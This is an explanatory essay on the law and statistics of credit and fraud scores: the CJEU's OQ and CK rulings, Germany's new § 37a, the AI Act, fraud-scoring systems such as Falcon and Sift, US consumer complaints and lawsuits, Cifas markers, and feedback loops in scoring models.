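The case that changed SCHUFA's position began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

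OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) how to read Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court had never interpreted this article before. Its judgment of December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), takes the three conditions in turn:

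1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court found the concept broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA computed a probability from personal data by machine, which fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, so nobody seriously disputed this point.
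3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU accepted that finding and held that the score itself therefore affected the person significantly.

A credit bureau makes an automated decision when it scores a person and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

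The Court supported this reading by considering what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would then have a right to an explanation from the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but it would owe her no explanation because it had made no decision. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and closed it by treating the score itself as a decision.

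Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not a person invokes it. A bureau whose scores fall under it may produce them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. The safeguards include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to challenge the decision. Germany had a law on scoring, but it regulated only the *use* of scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, and the CJEU left the question for it to decide.

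The ruling's effect depends on how the relying party uses the score. The bureau may have made a decision if a bank refuses everybody below a cutoff, but not if another bank treats the same score as one factor among many. vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organizations, objects in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (2025) that applicants cannot see how either bank uses the score, so they cannot know which rights they have against the bureau. A regional court in Bamberg found that SCHUFA's score largely guided the banks, but it was deciding only one man's claim. vzbv wanted the law to presume that every bureau score is decisive unless the company requesting it first proves to the bureau that it gives scores less weight.

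### What an explanation must contain

The second judgment came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known as CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The GDPR entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at the score. A Vienna court then had to enforce that decision, and it needed to know what information the company still had to give CK.

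cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes how the Vienna court leaned towards extensive disclosure. The court's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores other people received under the same rule in the six months before and after CK was scored.

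The CJEU's answer of February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, required less than that but far more than Dun & Bradstreet had given. According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch quotes passages in which the Court also rejected a detailed account of every step as neither concise nor understandable. The company must still provide an explanation if its model is complicated.

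These limits follow from the purpose of the explanation. CK had a right to challenge the decision, and to do so she had to be able to spot a wrong entry or an unreasonable use of a correct one. "We weighted your data equally" could be true of every customer, so it gives nobody anything to check. Two weeks later, the Austrian data protection authority likewise warned the finance industry in a circular that a blanket description would probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

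The Court suggested that one suitable method is to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Lawyers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, a notice might read, "Your score is 580. Without the missed payment in March it would have been 640." American reason codes would include the missed payment but need not show how much it lowered the score.

Even this explanation would be incomplete for CK, because Dun & Bradstreet can calculate that the score would rise to 640, but only the phone company knows whether 640 is enough for a contract. The ruling in OQ's case lets people question the issuer, but the relying party usually still sets the cutoff.

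The Court ruled that a company can't decide for itself to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret. It must give that part to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The formula can therefore still stay secret. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that excluded access as a rule if it would endanger a trade secret.

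The procedure may be fair, but it is so slow that few people would go through it for a €10 phone contract. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the CJEU's judgment, and CK waited more than five years from the first Austrian court decision.

### Germany's new law and SCHUFA's new score

The German government tried to fix its scoring law in 2024, but the bill lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed. A second attempt succeeded, and a new § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on November 20, 2026. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text, which allows scoring under conditions. Issuers may not use a person's name, age, sex, address data, social media data, bank account transactions, or sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. They also may not score minors.

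A person who asks must receive, normally within a month:

- the personal data and criteria behind the score
- the relative weight of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria that influenced the score most
- an account of how much the particular score can tell a relying party
- the scores themselves and who received them.

In 2014, the Federal Court of Justice protected the weights, among other things. The law also lets people contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human decide.

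Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objected that an earlier draft's absolute ban on address data would endanger fraud prevention and that the bill went further than the CJEU required. vzbv, by contrast, asks whether the law reliably covers every external credit score. The wording of § 37a contains no test of whether the relying party draws strongly on the score. But vzbv pointed out in 2025 that EU law lets Germany regulate bureau scores only where they are decisive, so a bureau could still argue that a particular score falls outside the law.

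SCHUFA had changed its score before the law took effect. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* dates the switch to March 16, 2026, and reports that the old method used 250 criteria. The new one has twelve, each with its own points, according to the consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026). Fiedler (2026) writes in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that people can look up the criteria and calculate the score themselves. In form, the new score is much like the cardboard scorecard of the 1950s. SCHUFA's chief executive promised that consumers and businesses would see the same number.

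People still complained about their scores. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) draws on cases that people brought to consumer advice centers between March and May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated a short history, normal at that age, as a risk. Others had lost points for switching to cheaper providers. One man could correct the age of his address only by paying for an official certificate of residence.

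The advice centers pick out striking cases, so these complaints can't show how common such problems are. Some of the apparent downgrades may also come from comparing two different scales. But several people said SCHUFA had answered specific questions with general explanations, the same failing the CJEU criticized in CK's case.

The man with the savings probably could have calculated his 695 points. He objected that the criteria ignored his money, and publishing the points does not address that. The case about the address raises another problem, because § 37a bans "address data" without defining it, so a criterion based on how long someone has lived at an address may or may not fall under the ban.

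### The credit directive and the AI Act

The Consumer Credit Directive places duties on the lender. The national rules under it apply from November 20, 2026, according to the Austrian parliament's website. Under Article 18, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, give their own view and request a review. A lender that refuses credit must also say whether it used automated processing. The assessment need not be solely automated, so a bank can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result. The directive covers loans and some forms of deferred payment, but not an ordinary refusal of a phone contract.

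The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats credit scoring as a product safety matter. Its list of high-risk systems, Annex III, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The same entry exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. A bank's credit model can therefore be high-risk while the fraud model that blocks the same customer's card payments is not, even if both make mistakes equally often.

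The GDPR has no matching exemption. Its preamble mentions fraud monitoring only as a purpose for which a law may authorize automated decisions.

The AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start of the duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems in Annex III, so the date for credit scoring depends on the amended text. In Germany, a law in the federal gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), makes the financial regulator BaFin responsible for supervising AI systems that banks and other firms it oversees use in regulated financial business.

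Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a significant decision about them. According to cdbf.ch, the judgment in CK's case will probably help courts decide what that explanation must contain.

### A blocked agent

Suppose Maria asks an AI assistant to buy a train ticket. The ticket website gets agent trust scores from an outside company and blocks every agent that scores below 60. The assistant scores 52, so the site blocks it. Can Maria demand an explanation from the company that issued the score?

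Two of the conditions in OQ's case look easy to meet. The process is fully automated, and a site that *always* blocks below a threshold relies on the score even more heavily than the banks did. The score could therefore count as a decision even though the website does the blocking. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions with credit bureaus.

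It is much less clear that the score concerns Maria. The GDPR covers information about identifiable people and defines profiling as evaluating personal aspects of a human being. If a million people use the assistant and share its score of 52, the number describes a product. If the issuer scores a wallet or account that only Maria uses, it is probably processing her personal data. Even then, the score might reflect the software's behavior more than hers.

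The CJEU broadened the meaning of "decision" in Article 22 to prevent gaps in protection, but it did not extend data protection law to ratings of software. The ruling therefore gives Maria little support if she argues that Article 22 applies because a decision affects her.

The effect on her may also be too small. If she can buy the ticket on the site herself in two minutes, a court would probably not call the block significant. Her case would be stronger if she relied on the assistant because of a disability, or if the site handled medical appointments or welfare claims. The €10 phone contract case suggests that a small sum does not rule out a claim, although the Court was deciding what an explanation must contain, not how serious a refusal has to be.

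If Maria met all these conditions, the issuer would need one of the three legal grounds for its automated decision. Protecting a website is a good reason to block abusive agents, but the GDPR's preamble again treats security as a purpose for which a law may authorize automated decisions. Germany's § 37a might not help the issuer, because it covers predictions about the behavior of a "natural person".

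Maria would probably lose if the score belonged to a shared product, but she would have a reasonable case if it belonged to her own account and the block deprived her of something important. She would also have to find out that a score caused the block, and the assistant may tell her only that the purchase failed. The assistant's operator could make better use of an explanation, since it can change the software. But if the operator is a company, it has no right to one under the GDPR, which protects only natural persons.

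## Secret fraud scores for shoppers and cardholders

In America and Europe, a borrower who is refused credit has some legal right to find out why, but a shopper whose card payment fails usually learns only that it failed. The software behind the refusal may well have generated reasons, but it sends those reasons to the bank or the shop.

### Falcon

In the early 1990s, a bank's main defense against card fraud was to close an account once the customer reported the card missing. That did not help with counterfeits, because the customer still had the real card and noticed nothing until the monthly statement. Some banks also checked accounts against simple rules that combined two or three facts. In September 1992, HNC Software, a San Diego company, offered a more flexible system called Falcon. According to a press release posted to the Cypherpunks mailing list (1993), Falcon compared each payment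 request with the cardholder's usual purchases and with the latest trends in fraud.

HNC's patent, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues (1998), in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, explains the method:

1. The developers collect two years of past transactions, along with customer records and a list of the accounts that suffered fraud.
2. The system condenses each customer's history into a short profile of spending patterns, which it can look up quickly when a new payment arrives.
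3. A neural network learns from the past cases. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a curve. The training software compares the network's answer with what really happened and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
4. For each new payment, the network combines the details with the customer's profile and produces a score. The bank sets a cutoff, and its analysts look at the accounts above it.

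Unlike a scorecard, a neural network can also learn combinations of facts. For example, it might learn that one cardholder often spends $900 and often shops far from home, but never does both at once.

The developers trained the network on about ten honest accounts for every fraudulent one. Real fraud is much rarer, so training at its natural rate would have given the network few examples of fraud to learn from. The network's raw output will overstate the chance of fraud in live payments unless someone corrects for the training ratio, but it can still rank payments correctly by risk.

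The analyst's screen showed the score, the reasons for it, the account's transactions over the past six months, and the customer's phone number with the best time to call. FICO, the credit-score firm, bought HNC about ten years later, and its *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* calls the part that produced the reasons the "Reason Reporter". So Falcon could give reasons for a neural network's score in the 1990s, but it gave them only to the analyst, not to the cardholder.

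Banks reported good early results. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that Colonial National Bank cut its losses from counterfeit cards and cards stolen in the mail by as much as 50% after installing Falcon. Mellon Bank, which used a competing neural network, found four frauds a day, 28 times its previous rate, and reduced its follow-up calls to about 120. If that meant 120 calls a day, investigators made about 30 calls for each fraud they found.

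### From one bank's records to shared networks

A small group of banks combined their data to train Falcon because growing fraud threatened the whole industry, according to Machine Learning Times. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used the system, as American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported. *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) announced a joint model that would combine data on cardholders, merchants and places. Two years later, the payment processor First Data agreed to offer an online version to internet shops, according to Internet News' *First Data to Employ HNC's eFalcon Fraud Detector* (2000). Falcon now protects more than 4 billion cards, according to FICO's *Fraud Prevention*, and over 10,000 institutions contribute data.

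Card fraud fell, from about 0.18% of US card activity in 1992 to about 0.05% in 2014 according to *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* by Horan (2014), who ran FICO's fraud business. The starting point is uncertain, since Machine Learning Times gives the early rate as almost 1% of transactions. Banks also changed much else in those years, so it's hard to say how much scoring contributed.

Online shopping changed the evidence available for detecting fraud, because the shop never sees the card and a thief needs only its number. Fraud-detection companies such as Sift, founded in 2011, therefore began to track devices, accounts and behavior across many shops. If someone uses a phone to order food with a stolen card on one client's site, Sift can flag the phone when it turns up on another's.

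Such sharing helps honest newcomers, because a shop that has never seen a customer can use that person's record from elsewhere. But it also spreads mistakes. Suppose three shops each wrongly refuse 1% of honest customers. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three refuse a given honest customer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. If their errors all come from the same wrong flags on customers' phones, the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

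### Why most alarms are false

Fraud scores face a basic difficulty, which is that nearly all payments are honest. Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A system catches 800 of the frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of the good payments:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

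If the shop blocks every payment the system flags, it turns away 9,990 good payments, about 12 for each fraud it stops. Only 7.4% of the blocked payments are fraudulent, even though the system correctly clears 99% of good payments. For the shop to block no more than one good payment per fraud stopped, the system would have to flag less than 0.1% of good payments.

The ratio gets worse as fraud becomes rarer. With 500 frauds in the million, the same system would stop 400 and block 9,995 good payments, or about 25 for each fraud stopped. If a fraud team drives criminals away, a larger share of the payments it blocks will be good ones unless it also improves its model or raises the cutoff.

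The rules that Falcon replaced could be much worse. HNC's patent gives a hypothetical rule that catches 20% of frauds, with 200 false alarms for each fraud caught. A stricter version reduces that to 20 false alarms but catches only 8% of frauds. However, a false alarm in those days often meant a phone call from the bank, whereas a website today may refuse the order.

Whether a shop should refuse an order depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose every order is for $100, a good sale earns the shop $20, and a fraudulent one costs it $80 in goods. Blocking the 9,990 good orders would lose the shop $199,800 in profit, while stopping the 800 frauds would save only $64,000. The shop should refuse an order only if the chance of fraud is above 20%, where the expected losses from accepting and refusing are equal (0.2 × $80 = 0.8 × $20).

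A one-time code would work better for most of the flagged orders. If 95% of honest shoppers enter the code correctly and no thief can, the shop loses about 500 good sales, or $10,000, and still saves the $64,000. This calculation leaves out chargeback fees, customers who never return, and the shopper's own loss, which could be far more than $20 if the order was for medicine or the last seat on a flight.

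Reliable figures on false declines are hard to find, partly because nobody learns how most blocked payments would have turned out. In the best-known estimate, from 2015, the market research firm Javelin Strategy & Research found that about 15% of US cardholders had at least one legitimate payment declined over suspected fraud in a year. Those payments totaled about $118 billion, compared with about $9 billion in actual card fraud.

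That is roughly 13 to 1, but it isn't the same ratio as in the table. Javelin compared dollars and counted fraud that happened, while the table counts fraud that a system stopped. The $118 billion is also not all lost business, since many shoppers would have paid with another card, and the estimate is more than ten years old. I would rely on it only to show that false declines are common and can involve more money than the fraud itself.

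### A 400-page file

In April 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sift judged people's trustworthiness using 16,000 factors but could not produce a file on any person by name. Sift began offering such files that June. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times requested hers and described it in *I got access to my secret consumer score. Now you can, too*, available from the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

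The file was more than 400 pages long. It held every message Hill had sent to Airbnb hosts, including complaints about a musty house and a flooded bathroom, years of food orders from Yelp, and a log of each time she had opened the Coinbase app on her phone. Many entries had percentages for whether an action looked normal, fraudulent or like an attempt to take over her account, but the file had no overall score.

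Sift described its score in two ways. A spokeswoman had compared it to a credit score for trustworthiness, on a scale of 0 to 100, according to The Hill's *Advocates push FTC crackdown on secret consumer scores*. Jason Tan, the chief executive, told Hill that Sift predicts the risk of particular events at particular times. Hill's file fits Tan's description better, but a shopper refused on several sites because of one bad flag could reasonably see the score as a rating of the person.

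Few people asked for their files. Tan said Sift hadn't seen much of a response, and Zeta Global, a company that scores customers for marketing, had received ten requests. Most people had never heard of these firms. Not every request succeeded. Hill never got her report from the customer-service company Kustomer, and a HuffPost reporter who wrote to Sift and another firm that November had received no files when the article came out.

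Hill credits this new openness largely to privacy laws, above all California's Consumer Privacy Act, which was due to take effect in 2020. Sift also gave access to people in states where no law required it. But a right to see data is different from a right to an explanation, so a person could read all 400 pages without learning which entry, if any, had led a shop to refuse an order.

### Two complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

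On June 24, 2019, the California consumer group #REPRESENT asked the FTC to investigate secret consumer scoring. Its *Secret Surveillance Scoring* (2019) covers scores used for pricing, customer service, housing and jobs as well as fraud. The group objected that companies hide the existence of the scores, the data and its sources, the algorithm and the result, so nobody can correct a mistake. It wanted the FTC to ban the scores if the agency found them unfair or deceptive.

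#REPRESENT argued that companies treated ordinary behavior, such as paying for fast delivery or returning goods, as a sign of possible fraud. Riskified, which approves or refuses orders for online shops, looked at browsing behavior, transaction data and location. One shopper whose order was refused complained of "no explanation, no appeal."

Both kinds of behavior may well be more common among thieves, who want the goods before the cardholder notices. The base-rate example shows that a factor can be useful and still flag mostly honest people. #REPRESENT's point about secrecy is stronger. Credit reports often contain errors even though people can inspect them, and there is no reason to expect files that nobody inspects to be more accurate.

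The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, filed the second complaint, *In re Airbnb*, in February 2020. It concerns a patent Airbnb owns for rating people's trustworthiness. The patent describes a system that searches social media and other public sources for signs of traits such as "badness", neuroticism and narcissism. The system can also adjust a person's score according to the scores of people they know.

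EPIC argued that the ratings were unfair under the FTC Act because guests could neither understand nor challenge them. It also argued that they were consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and that Airbnb was therefore a consumer reporting agency. The complaint has two weak points. First, a patent describes what a company might build, which may not be what it uses, though Airbnb did confirm that it scores every reservation for risk using hundreds of signals. Second, the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that supplies reports to third parties, while Airbnb appears to score bookings for its own use.

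The FTC has announced no finding on either complaint. *Trust in Trustworthiness Ratings?*, a note by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the agency does not generally respond in public to complaints from outside groups, so its silence does not mean that it cleared the companies. The FTC later began a study of how companies use personal data to set prices, another of #REPRESENT's concerns. According to the journalist Dayen, the agency published early summaries in January 2025 but never completed the study.

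### The case about returned goods

Some shoppers went to court instead. The Retail Equation, another company in #REPRESENT's petition, scores shoppers who return goods and advises the shop whether to accept the return. #REPRESENT counted 34,000 US stores that used it. The company says it considers how often someone returns goods, what the goods are worth, whether there is a receipt, and what the person has bought before. It also says a refusal means that the person's history resembles patterns often seen in fraud, not that the return was fraudulent.

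Shadi Hayden and other shoppers sued the company and a group of retailers in July 2020, after shops refused their returns. They alleged that the scores also drew on social media, on people with the same address or family name, and on whoever else was in the shop at the time. A judge dismissed their first complaint as "too vague" about the data, according to CDIA, the credit reporting industry's trade association. The shoppers then filed a more detailed complaint.

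In the second ruling, *Shadi Hayden v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the credit reporting claim for good on May 4, 2022. It reasoned that a consumer report must bear on someone's eligibility for credit or another purpose on the statute's list. A shop that accepts a return isn't lending anything, since it already has the customer's money. The shoppers replied that this made them the creditors and the shop the debtor. The court answered that even then, the score would not concern the *consumer's* eligibility for credit.

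The court also dismissed the other claims, except the one for invasion of privacy. The shoppers could not sue under California's privacy act because it lets individuals sue only over failures of data security, and the retailers had shared the data on purpose. On the invasion of privacy claim, Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims Including CCPA Claim* (2022) explains that the court distinguished the alleged use of social media and personal relationships from routine business practice. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

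### Are fraud scores consumer reports?

Whether credit reporting law covers the information depends on what the business relying on it uses it for. The distinction can be narrow. TeleCheck and Certegy advise shops on whether to accept a customer's check, much as The Retail Equation advises them on returns. The FTC treats TeleCheck as a consumer reporting agency, so when a shop declines a check on its advice, the customer can dispute the information and have it investigated. TeleCheck and Certegy each paid $3.5 million to settle charges that they had broken the credit reporting law.

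| Score or report | Decision | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Check screening (TeleCheck, Certegy) | Whether a shop accepts a check | FTC applies the credit reporting law |
| Bank account screening (Early Warning, Chex Systems) | Whether a bank opens an account | A refused applicant must get an adverse-action notice |
| Return scores (The Retail Equation) | Whether a shop accepts a return | Not a consumer report, according to one district court |
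| Airbnb's ratings | Whether a guest may book | EPIC says they are consumer reports; no ruling |
| Sift's scores | Whether a website accepts an order or account | No ruling |

A customer could therefore have more rights when a shop refuses a check than when the same shop refuses a return. I think the court's reasoning is incomplete. The definition of a consumer report, which the court quotes, also covers any purpose that another section of the act permits, including a legitimate business need in connection with a transaction the consumer starts. Returning a sweater looks like such a transaction, but the court discussed only credit. Its ruling does not bind other courts.

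One of The Retail Equation's contracts called it a "consumer reporting agency", but the court held that this made no difference to the shoppers' case. The CFPB's *List of Consumer Reporting Companies* (2025) also includes the company and says it will give people a free report on request. But the CFPB's *2025 Consumer Reporting Company List* (2025) explains that the list includes any firm that describes itself as a consumer reporting agency or says it lets people see their data. Being listed therefore does not establish that The Retail Equation is legally a consumer reporting agency.

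The court observed in a footnote to the ruling that a shop can't be a consumer under the credit reporting law, which defines a consumer as an individual. A program can't be one either, so the question would be the same as under the GDPR, whether an agent's trust score is really about a person.

### The case for secrecy, and three replies

Fraud companies have a better reason than most to keep their methods secret. If a shop blocks any device that tries six cards in an hour, a thief who learns the rule will stop at five. Honest shoppers gain almost nothing from knowing the rule, because they rarely try six cards. Many other fraud signals are also side effects of stealing that a thief can avoid while stealing just as much. Borrowers also try to improve their scores artificially, but some ways of raising a credit score, such as paying bills on time, make a person a better risk.

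One reply is to disclose the information only to the person it concerns, much as Sift did with its files. The public and competitors see nothing, and an explanation that arrives two weeks later is of little use to a thief whose stolen card will stop working tomorrow. But someone who has taken over an account may be able to pose as its owner, and a gang could compare the explanations its members receive. Many companies therefore ask for a photo of a driver's license, which protects the file but makes a person worried about privacy send the company more data.

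A company can also name the factors and keep the weights secret. Airbnb did so in August 2022, when it announced software to stop guests from booking houses for parties. The factors included a guest's reviews, how long the guest had used Airbnb, the length of the trip, the distance to the listing, and whether the booking was for a weekend. Guests who look too risky can book only a private room or a hotel room.

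This list probably doesn't help people who want to throw a party. They could book a longer stay, but that costs money, and they can't produce years of good reviews overnight. Factors that are hard to fake are fairly safe to disclose. The list did help critics. EPIC objected in *Supplemental information concerning In re Airbnb complaint* (2022) that the distance factor could keep people from mostly minority areas out of certain places, and that the weekend factor could hurt people who can't get time off during the week. EPIC offered no evidence that either had happened, but it could not have raised such specific objections to a secret list. A refused guest, though, would still not know which factor had counted. American credit law solves that problem by requiring lenders to give the principal reasons for each refusal.

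In its letter, EPIC also asked the FTC to require Airbnb to undergo independent tests of the system's accuracy and civil rights effects before using it, and to publish the results. A tester can examine the whole model without revealing it to thieves, and can check things no single customer could, such as whether most of the 9,990 good payments in the example came from a few neighborhoods. But good average results do not help a person whose phone was wrongly flagged.

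I think the argument for secrecy is convincing for cutoffs and for signals that a thief could easily avoid, but much weaker for the facts in a person's file. Suppose a shop tells a customer, "We refused your order because someone used this phone with a stolen card in March." A thief would already know that, but a student who bought the phone second-hand in April would not, and could now show the receipt.

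### Cifas

Cifas, a British non-profit whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies, runs the National Fraud Database. When a member concludes that someone has committed or attempted fraud, it can record a marker against that person in the database, which other members check when the person applies to them. Such a marker normally stays for six years.

A Cifas marker is an accusation by a named organization about a particular event, whereas a fraud score is an estimate. Cifas therefore requires the member filing it to have reasonable grounds to believe that a fraud took place, and evidence strong enough to report the matter to the police with confidence. Other members who find the marker are supposed to look into the case themselves, not refuse an application just because the marker exists.

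People can ask Cifas for a free copy of their record. Someone who disputes a marker complains first to the member that recorded it. If that member is a bank or other financial firm, the person can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free alternative to the courts. The ombudsman checks whether the firm's evidence met the standard. It can tell the firm to remove the marker and pay compensation, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

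Many of these disputes involve young people who let stolen money pass through their accounts. The bank can usually prove that the money arrived, but it is harder to establish whether the account holder knew where it came from. In some published decisions, the ombudsman ordered the bank to remove the marker because it never gave the customer a proper chance to explain, or because the evidence suggested that somebody had tricked the customer. In others, the ombudsman upheld the marker because the customer's story kept changing or didn't match the bank records.

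The Cifas system can still do serious harm. A marker can make it very difficult to open a bank account, and many people learn they have one only after their bank has closed their account. A complaint can take months, and the marker usually stays in place during that time. The ombudsman can't hear complaints about Cifas members outside the financial sector.

The standard of proof would be hard to apply to card payments, because a bank has only a fraction of a second to approve a purchase and could not gather evidence good enough for the police in that time. It would be easier to apply to the flags that shops share about a person or a phone. A shop could still refuse a doubtful order at once, but it would need better evidence before warning other shops about the customer.

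## Feedback loops in credit files and fraud filters

A lender's decisions determine which outcomes end up in its files, and developers build the next score from those files. A mistaken score can therefore last for years, and it can do so in three ways:

- A bad score can cause the hardship it predicts, for instance by raising a borrower's interest rate until the loan becomes unaffordable.
- Because of selective labels, nobody finds out which refusals were wrong.
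- A thin file gives an unreliable score, lenders are wary of unreliable scores, and without loans the file stays thin.

The remedy depends on what causes the feedback loop. Lending to a few refused applicants would reveal wrong refusals, but it would not help a borrower who defaults because the interest rate is too high.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Its example is a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the applicant then defaults, the bank's prediction appears to have been right.

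Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They fit the model to the latest outcomes, put the new version to use, and repeat. Here is an invented example of what retraining does to the bank's model. At the bank's lowest interest rate, 6% of a group of borrowers would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add 0.4 points to the default rate:

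actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The first model learns from loans at the lowest interest rate and predicts that 6% will default. The bank charges for that risk, and 8.4% default. The retrained model predicts 8.4%, and about 9.4% default. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 10%, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. Perdomo and colleagues call the model at that point performatively stable, because retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives back the same model.

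An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes at that point would find no error, even though the bank's own pricing causes four of every ten defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth with a sharply defined minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In the example, it settles because the feedback of 0.4 is less than 1. With feedback of 1.2, the predictions would go from 6% to 13.2% to 21.8% and keep rising.

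According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), strong feedback can still be manageable, but only if the outcome depends partly on something the model does not influence, such as the 6% in the example. Developers can then make retraining settle by shrinking every prediction toward zero by a large enough factor. With feedback of 1.2 and every prediction cut in half, the predicted default rate would settle at 7.5%, while 15% of borrowers would default. The predictions would be far too low, but they would still rank borrowers by the part of their risk that the bank did not cause, provided the feedback was equally strong for everyone.

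Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback from three successive versions of a model by dividing the second change in predictions by the first. In the bank's case, the predictions rose by 2.4 points and then by 0.96, so the estimate is 0.96/2.4, or 0.4. This works only if nothing else changed in the meantime. A recession between two versions, for example, would spoil the estimate.

The feedback can also have the opposite effect, because a low score may prevent a default by keeping someone from borrowing too much. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. Both results assume that the bank learns what happens to every applicant.

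### Refused applicants leave no outcomes

Selective labels distort a model's testing as well as its training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved borrowers systematically misstate a lending model's accuracy across all applicants.

Wrong refusals are much harder to correct than wrong approvals because a lender that refuses a good risk gets no record of the mistake. If it accepts a bad risk, the default goes into its files, and the next model can learn from it.

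Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give a small example of how far wrong this can go. Suppose 90% of applicants rent their homes, 10% own them, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which it adds to owners' scores and subtracts from renters' scores. Anyone who scores zero or more gets a loan. If the lender saw outcomes for everybody, retraining would set the weight to zero and the lender would accept all applicants. But if the model starts with a slight preference for owners, the lender lends only to them, they all repay, and retraining pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. The lender ends up as far as possible from the right model, even though its decisions have no effect on who would repay.

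This example uses a deliberately crude model that cannot raise one group's score without lowering the other's. A more flexible model would avoid that error but would still have no evidence about renters.

Fraud filters have the same problem. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about the payment company Stripe, Manapat describes a team that trains a model on nine months of payments and blocks everything that scores above 50. A year later the team repeats the same steps with newer data, and the new model is much worse. Thieves do change their tactics, but Manapat attributes the sharp drop mainly to the first model, because the payments it blocked were missing from the second model's training data.

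### Why thin files stay thin

A credit score can be right on average and still predict poorly for individuals. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested this for American mortgage applicants, using credit records on 50 million people. They also faced the problem of selective labels, since a rejected applicant has no mortgage to default on. So they checked whether rejected applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

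A widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default 7 to 9% less well for minority and low-income applicants than for others, as measured by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a higher score than one who defaults. Training a separate model for each group made little difference, even with advanced machine learning. About half of the gap came from their credit files, which held fewer loans, shorter histories, less variety or more past defaults.

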